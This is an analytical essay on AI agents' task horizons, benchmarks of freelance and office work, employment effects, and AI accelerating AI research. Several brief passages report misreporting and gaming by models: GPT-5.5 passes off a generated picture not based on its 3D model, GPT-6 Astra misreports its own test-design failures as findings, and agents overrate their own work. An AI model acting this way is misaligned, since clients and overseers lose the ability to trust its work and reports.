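By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind about the agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis in which every model's failure rate fell as a task went on. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a third explanation, which doesn't involve steps. It treats a task's length like a chess opponent's rating, so that the agent wins or loses against the task as a whole.

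The three accounts make similar predictions near the 50% mark but different ones at high reliability. The table applies them to Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon h METR estimated at 320 minutes. For a task of length t, the predicted success rate is 0.5^(t/h) under the constant rate, roughly 0.5^((t/h)^0.6) under the falling rate, and h/(h + t) under the simplest form of the rating model.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate | Difficulty rating |
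|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 103 minutes | 48 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 49 minutes | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 4.6 minutes | 17 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| Wait from 50% to 99% success on the same task | 2.2 years | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |

The last row assumes that the time horizon at every reliability level doubles in 131 days. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher levels, but has not measured them. If the assumption holds, an employer who needs 99% reliability on a five-hour task would have to wait at least two years after an agent first managed it half the time, and the public chart would give warning of the change. An employer who accepts 80% would get only about seven months' warning on the constant-rate model.

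### Some tasks always fail

We cannot tell from the curves which explanation is right. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the rest have a half-life of one hour, and the failure rate within each task is constant. The average success rate on one-hour tasks is then 72%. A single constant failure rate would imply 4% on ten-hour tasks, but the average is 25%, because agents still complete half of the easier ones. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though no agent becomes more reliable as it works.

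Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of METR's usual shape are always compatible with a failure rate that rises within a task. Zhao therefore used repeated runs of the same task, which carry extra information. These showed no sign of a falling rate, and for the five leading models in METR's older data they suggested a rising one. The newer data also suggested a rising rate for most leading models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis also assumes, among other things, that difficulty per minute does not depend on task length. If it does, long tasks may simply be harder for AI than their human time suggests. Giving agents the same task at several lengths could separate these explanations.

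More usefully for employers, the repeated runs show that failures are strongly correlated. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance, at least one of four tries would succeed 94% of the time. With METR's pattern, and even odds on the mixed tasks, the figure is only 65%, because retrying does not help with a task the agent can never do. But all four tries would succeed 35% of the time instead of 6%.

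So an agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks may already be dependable for some firms' tasks and hopeless for others'. A firm with the right kind of task need not wait years for the average to reach 99%. This spreads out firms' switching points and makes the headline horizon a poor guide to when any particular firm will reach its own.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested reliability on very short tasks. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries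 and all the variants in a group. Independent errors alone can produce a drop of that size, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed only 89% of the time.

The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A job that involves reading pictures could therefore have a bottleneck at a step that a person finds trivial, even if the agent's average score on easy questions were excellent.

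### Past sixteen hours

METR's measurements became less precise just as the horizons became long enough to matter for whole jobs. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, those two ends are about sixteen months of progress apart, which is a very large error for a government or firm trying to work out how long it has left.

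The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly every task in the test. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of them and estimated the times for the others. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The limit is partly due to cost, because timing a month-long task means paying several experts for a month.

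To raise the ceiling, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America. These time estimates can be wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic timing error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. It could still be distorted if METR assigned stronger experts to the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

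Critics' more basic complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected METR horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR horizons in this comparison were extrapolated from a different index of ability rather than measured, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

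METR gives its own reasons to expect a gap. Its human experts come to each task without context, like new hires, and take longer than someone who knows the project. The tasks are well specified, and agents did worse on messier ones. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. At the recent pace, horizons take about fourteen months to grow tenfold, so a forecaster who knew the software horizon exactly could still be wrong by years about another occupation.

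## Do AI agents already finish whole jobs, and are employers replacing workers?

The most direct way to learn about other occupations is to give an agent work that a client has paid a person to do, and ask whether the client would have accepted the agent's version. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), released in October 2025 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, does this with 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, jewellery designs, music arrangements and data analyses. The freelancers reported that the projects took 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and clients paid about $600 on average.

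Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is an end-to-end test, so it scores only the finished project. Three trained judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The later scores in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Scores published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 |
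|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

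Hinchcliffe (2026) points out in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the best score has doubled about every three months. That pace cannot last much longer, because the score would pass 100% in about four months. Hinchcliffe also warns against reading 41.3% as a share of the world's jobs. RLI covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and leaves out anything that involves physical labour, dealing directly with a client, or results that take a long time to judge.

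People close to the test did not expect the rise. In June 2026 Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on RLI, said in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that "we are still in this very low region". Within weeks the record had almost quadrupled. RLI also has a finer score, for which judges compare two agents' attempts at the same project and decide which is closer to complete and which is better made. That score rose steadily from one model to the next while the automation rate stayed near zero. It showed that the agents were improving, but not when their work would become acceptable.

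### A better model or a better set-up?

Some of the rise comes from changes in how the researchers ran the test. In the first round, agents had a $30 budget per project and a one-hour limit, on computers with little of the relevant software installed, according to Scale Labs and Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). By July, an agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The budget rose to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

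Nobody has published a score for one of the 2025 agents in the July set-up, so the gain can't be split exactly between the models and the set-up. But the model clearly matters a great deal. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and better software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%. In July all three models had the full set-up, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, although with three times the budget.

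The first figure for Fable 5 was also incomplete. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a score of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that the judges could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%, which would still have been the highest at the time. The current figure is 15.8%.

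The cost of an agent's attempt also matters to clients. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $600 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $150, and checking the result takes $30 worth of the client's time. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. Trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. At the same cost per attempt, the client would on average lose about $85 a project with Fable 5's success rate and save about $68 with Fable 5.2's.

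A client like this would switch abruptly, but freelancers would lose only about 41% of the projects, because the agent still fails at the rest. For a $200 project, the median price in RLI, the agent would have to succeed 90% of the time before the client switched, unless the agent also cost less on smaller projects.

### Telling good work from bad

The example assumes that the client can recognise a failure. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate that step with an AI judge that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on four earlier systems, then applied it to two newer models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% for human judges. Human judges had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the AI judge passed.

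One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and agents are still weak at using that kind of software. Employers have had the same problem with reports. Fortune (2026) describes two reports, both full of fabrications, that the consultancy Deloitte delivered to government clients in Australia and Canada.

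The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress, but it would have given a warning too early. In July it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, the same score that Fable 5.1, a later and better model, has since received on the index.

In RLI's July round, the models' success rate was flat or rose slightly with the length of the project, whereas METR's time horizons assume that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game by playing it, both of which a professional does quickly. For this kind of work, whether a project includes a step that agents cannot do seems to matter more than how many steps it has.

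### High partial marks, no finished work

If a few missing skills are holding agents back, their work should earn high partial marks and still be unusable. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has looked for this pattern in its own work. Early in 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI several of his regular tasks, and it failed all of them. When asked to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack, for example, an agent transferred some of the text but made a mess of the footnotes. In forecasts published with the results, Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at that task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

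Epoch ran a larger test in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, one attempt, and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but that a manager would have rejected every piece or sent it back. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still drew a chart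 too crowded for readers to understand.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of general ability.

This looks like the bottleneck pattern, but an agent can also get low marks for finished work because it does every part badly. It then has no single bottleneck and needs to improve at everything. In RLI's first round, judges attributed 45.6% of failures to poor quality, often work that looked like a child's or an amateur's. By October, the failures Epoch reported were more concentrated. The best models did well at coding, data analysis and other clearly defined work, but badly where they had to judge what mattered or whether a result made sense.

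Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, found much the same with the newest model. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months, and checks found no major errors. But the first version was dull, the second was a children's game, and some of its readings of poems ignored what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after being told about it.

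Noticing one's own mistakes was the earlier example of a single missing skill that might be holding back automation in many occupations. The Center for AI Safety has some direct evidence that lacking this skill limits agents. Its researchers found that agents overrate their own work and that adding the critic improved the results.

Mollick's website also shows how little protection a bottleneck can give. The work still depended on his taste, but he supplied it in a few messages instead of doing months of work. If a task like that were somebody's job, nearly all the paid hours could disappear even though the bottleneck remained. An agent that fails Epoch's standard might also reduce employment. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report but only six to correct an agent's draft. Three people can then produce what five did before, even though none of the drafts is acceptable without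 correction.

Epoch found that no model could do any of the tasks, partly because of how it chose them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right at the first attempt, and Epoch has partly handed that step to AI. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, the test will always show that AI can do none of the remaining tasks. The chart task is also the only one here known to have been handed to AI, even partly, and nobody lost a job as a result.

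### What a clean brief leaves out

OpenAI's GDPval gives a much higher figure than either RLI or Epoch's test. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. One task is to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with RLI and APEX-Agents, which tests work in banking, consulting and corporate law. The table gives the best scores in February 2026.

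| | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| RLI | 29 hours | 4% |

GDPval's 74% combines the 60% of comparisons in which experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work with the 14% they called a tie. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only the middle score, so task length does not explain the differences. GDPval tasks come with a clear request and no irrelevant material, and usually require text or office files. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to find the useful documents among unrelated ones, and RLI tasks mostly require visual or audio work. A government judging in February whether AI could do office work would have reached very different conclusions depending on which benchmark it used.

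More recent GDPval results are hard to compare with human performance. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, reports that Claude Opus 5 led the second edition of GDPval-AA, an outside version of the test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 1,861 points. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA began as a contest between models on the public tasks, with an AI judge and no human work for comparison. A rating of that sort shows which model is ahead, but not how a model compares with the employee a firm is thinking of replacing.

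All three tests leave out much of what happens in a job. The agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It doesn't have to find out what the client really wants, respond to comments halfway through, or know the employer's policies and plans. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score would not mean AI could replace these professions. They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

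That seems right as a description of the work, but how many people will do it remains uncertain. Planning and checking may be the bottleneck tasks. If so, employment depends on how much more work clients want, as with the pharmacist who does only handovers.

Price is another reason that test results differ from what happens in the labour market. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, since many tasks are not worth what Fable 5.2 costs. They tested 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and finance. That is a sensible way to track the leading models, but as a way to track employment it would miss many workers whose tasks a cheaper model might soon do well enough.

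### Who uses AI at work?

AI use at work is now common but mostly occasional. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled. Occasional users may therefore soon use AI more often.

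*A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found AI adoption falls well short of the industry's claims. Earlier estimates from the same bank help explain why employment has changed so little. In August 2025, American workers used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours, which saved about 1.6% of all working hours. Even if employers had cut jobs to match all the time saved, they would have cut only about one job in sixty.

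### Are employers replacing people?

The best-known evidence of job losses concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They grouped occupations by exposure to AI and compared age groups within the same firms, so that one company's bad year would not distort the result. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Among software developers of that age, it fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

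The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do the work for them rather than to help them do it. That fits substitution, as does Fortune's report that companies using AI are more likely to automate the routine tasks they once gave to beginners.

The decline may have other causes. American interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change made software development more expensive. The Stanford economists found similar results when they left out technology firms, which weakens these explanations but doesn't rule them out. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because the decline began soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when models were far worse at finishing work than they are now. Firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation of better models, or something else may have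 started the decline.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard, tracked 285,000 American firms and identified those that had advertised for staff to bring generative AI into the business. From early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer junior workers, not because more of them left. But firms that advertise for such staff are unusual and might have changed their hiring anyway.

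By contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that the effect of chatbot use on earnings and hours was close to zero. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and teaching, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared changes in earnings and hours between chatbot users and non-users, and could rule out an average effect of more than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time.

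This is the stronger design for measuring how chatbot use affects people who already have jobs, but it is less useful for studying people who were never hired. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation. If their number falls by 13% and nothing else changes, total employment falls by only about 1%, which most studies would miss. The Danish and American results could therefore both be right, even if the two countries' labour markets were alike.

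Broader statistics show little change. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab found that 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of American occupations was changing slightly faster than it had when the internet was spreading. Part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise since late 2022 in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. They did find that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, a result at the edge of statistical significance.

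The clearest change in the employment data so far is therefore a slow fall in entry-level hiring in some occupations, with no sudden loss of jobs in any of them. An early sign of replacement would probably appear in hiring, as it did in breeding when horses were replaced.

But it is too early to say how agents will affect employment. The American payroll data end in 2025, when the best agent on RLI could finish one project in forty, so they describe employers who had AI that was useful mainly as an assistant. An agent that finishes two projects in five is less than a month old. Stable employment among experienced workers is weak evidence either way, since employment in an occupation can hold up or even grow until AI takes over the last task.

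### Questions at Anthropic

*Horses*, by Andy Jones, describes a small case of AI replacing human work. Answering new employees' technical questions was a large part of Jones's job as an early Anthropic researcher in 2024. He and other long-serving colleagues answered about 4,000 a month. In December 2024, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month.

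If the number of questions fell by a constant percentage each week, it halved in a little over 11 weeks. The developer in the first example needed 161 days to respond to a test result. In that time, the number of questions would have fallen by about three quarters.

This is much faster than anything in the employment statistics, partly because nobody at Anthropic had to reorganise a department or dismiss anyone. Each new employee chose whom to ask, and Claude answered instantly and was always available, which also explains why the number of questions rose more than sevenfold. Anthropic's staff were probably also more willing to trust Claude than most people would be, and answering questions was only one of Jones's tasks. The essay gives a good example of a task passing suddenly from a person to AI after years in which language models improved yet answered none of these questions, though Jones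 still had a job afterwards.

### Taxis without drivers

Driving a taxi is closer to a whole job, and its bottleneck was easy to see. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. For years its cars did nearly all the driving, while an employee sat at the wheel to take over in the rare moments when they couldn't. A taxi that needs a person for one minute in a thousand miles saves no wages, because the person has to be in the car the whole way.

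The public could track progress because California made companies report how often a human had to take over from the car during tests. Waymo's cars went about 5,000 miles between takeovers in 2016 and about 30,000 in 2020. These numbers are a rough guide at best, because companies had some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report and chose the roads they drove on. Still, the sixfold improvement replaced almost no drivers.

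Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. It was providing 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 250,000 by April 2025. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) puts the figure in November at more than half a million. Uber alone was providing about 36 million trips a day worldwide in mid-2025, roughly 500 times as many. Each Waymo car replaces its driver completely, but the trade as a whole has changed gradually, because more rides require more vehicles and each new city requires mapping, testing and permission. Regulators can also withdraw permission. In November California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure, and the company stopped freeway rides across the country.

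Ride counts do not show how many drivers have lost work, because some passengers would otherwise have walked or stayed at home. How many drivers are replaced will probably depend on the price of the ride. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, and lists driving among the most exposed work. But robots are cheaper than people for just 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Most manual workers would already have had a warning from a test of what robots can do. Taxi drivers would learn more from the price of a driverless ride in their city, and from the arrival of cars with a Waymo employee at the wheel, months before the service opens.

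## What happens when the job being automated is AI research?

In most occupations, job losses have little to do with whether AI has gained a dangerous ability. AI research is the exception, because Shevlane and colleagues include building further AI systems in their list of dangerous abilities. AI that could do a research team's work might make every other ability on that list arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for each one.

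AI could speed up research dangerously even if no researcher lost their job. A laboratory could keep all its researchers, give them the tasks AI could not yet do, and still make several years' progress in one year. Its staff numbers would not reflect the speedup. For warning, the important question is how research speeds up as AI takes over more of the tasks.

### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer design gives a first answer. In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation achieves little while the rest runs at its old speed. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes

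1/((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. If AI does its share instantly, this is simply 1/(1 − s). Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times as fast at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes with the last tasks.

Faster research should also help AI learn the remaining tasks sooner, a feedback loop like the one in Jones and Tonetti's model. Suppose a laboratory working at its original speed would automate another tenth of its research every year. If doubling the speed of research also doubles the pace of automation, AI will do all of the laboratory's research in 5 × (1 − s)² years, where s is the share already automated.

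| Share automated | Speed of research | Time left without the loop | Time left with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 2 | 5 years | 15 months |
| 67% | 3 | 3.3 years | 203 days |
| 75% | 4 | 2.5 years | 114 days |
| 90% | 10 | 1 year | 18 days |
| 99% | 100 | 37 days | 4 hours |

This laboratory's research would speed up gradually, taking nearly four of the five years to double in speed. But if the laboratory needed 161 days to respond, like the developer in the first example, an alert level set at three times the original speed would let it finish responding only about six weeks before full automation, and one set at four times would be too late.

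The example exaggerates how much research would speed up as the last tasks are automated. If AI were only ten times as fast as people at its tasks, research would go 5.3 times as fast at 90% automation and 9.2 times as fast at 99%, and could never go more than ten times as fast. The last tasks may also be unusually hard to automate, as weeding corn was for tractor makers. Researchers also have to wait for their experiments, however quickly they think.

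### Can ideas outrun experiments?

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, and that takes computing power, or compute. If AI multiplies research labour while compute stays the same, untested ideas may pile up. How much that matters depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. The table shows how much faster research goes with fixed compute if labour and compute start out equally important.

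| Research labour | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1.35 | 1.98 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | Unlimited |

It would be hard to learn σ early. In the first row, doubling the labour gives much the same speed-up in every column, so a laboratory that had seen only modest gains could hardly tell whether they were near a ceiling or would grow much larger.

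The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2025 that bottlenecks limit what AI can do for research in general, because the tasks AI does poorly come to determine how fast research moves. Attempts to measure σ for AI research have given very different answers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, σ was about 2.6, which would mean that labour could easily make up for scarce compute. In another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, σ was about zero, which would make extra labour almost useless. With so few companies, the result depends largely on what counts as an experiment.

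Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute drives progress in algorithms. This assumption rules out an acceleration from software alone, and implies that time horizons will grow more slowly if compute growth slows. Their model fits the data from 2019 to 2025, but compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates over that period, so the data can't show what would happen if research labour multiplied and compute did not.

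People who expect a rapid acceleration reply that better algorithms let a laboratory do more with the compute it already has. If a new method halves the compute needed for a result, the same machines can run twice as many experiments. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli models both sides of the argument together. In the model, AI takes over more research tasks as it becomes more capable, and does more of each task per unit of compute as it becomes more efficient. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and no extra people, both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Recent capability gains look fast enough, while efficiency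 gains are close to the borderline. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

Some algorithms are worthwhile only in large training runs, so researchers with a fixed amount of compute might never discover their value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. If a company credits the whole improvement to its researchers, it overstates what they could achieve without more compute. Davidson expects the error to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in that time. That is a guess about how companies keep their records,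 and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, the company's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

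Hours and dollars measure how much the agents run rather than how much they achieve. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since records began in January 2025, but their compute had grown too. The agents' success rate on tasks that researchers gave them generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents did.

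OpenAI describes research as something close to O-ring production, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time. It names compute as another limit. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems, and within a week the number of processors working on models of that class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to work on other models. This suggests compute was already scarce, since researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run.

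The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate is 1.4 when every developer's models are included, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models.

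METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. These two findings are compatible. Progress had roughly doubled while humans were still a bottleneck, and under Amdahl's law, AI has to do only half the work for research to double in speed.

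Anthropic's code output helps show how rigid the bottleneck is. Its programmers merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, according to METR's summary of an analysis by its researcher Thomas Kwa. If useful research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could rise eightfold only if coding had originally taken at least seven eighths of everyone's time. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make individual researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. Much of the extra code is worth little if, as one reader objected, people test more ideas when code is easier to produce but don't find good ones any more often.

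### Working back from a doubling

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If they supplied between half and two thirds of past progress, they must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total.

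Cotra widens that range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and compute are equally important and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

The squaring works only at σ = 1. With σ at 0.5 and fixed compute, no amount of labour would make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If compute for experiments stayed on its old trend, σ would have to be above about 0.57 for that speed-up, well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues similarly, without the algebra, that a doubling without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest bottleneck views that some economists hold. Compute could still become the limit somewhat later,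 which Davidson always thought more plausible.

The main question now is whether compute did stay on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. Tadepalli borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, making progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if only labour increases, but 2.5 times as much if compute increases in proportion. Allowing for the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

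METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a company can keep its training runs on trend while using more compute for experiments. If Anthropic's researchers had twice as much compute for experiments as the old trend would have given them, even a σ of 0.5 would fit the acceleration, and labour would need to rise only 3.3-fold. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the objection shows how much the amount of experiment compute matters, but that amount is still unknown.

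In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. If algorithms supplied four fifths of earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.25 times as fast to double the total, which takes about five times the labour at σ = 1. Kaplan's account therefore lowers the speed-up that researchers must have had, and it means that less of the progress has to wait for bigger training runs.

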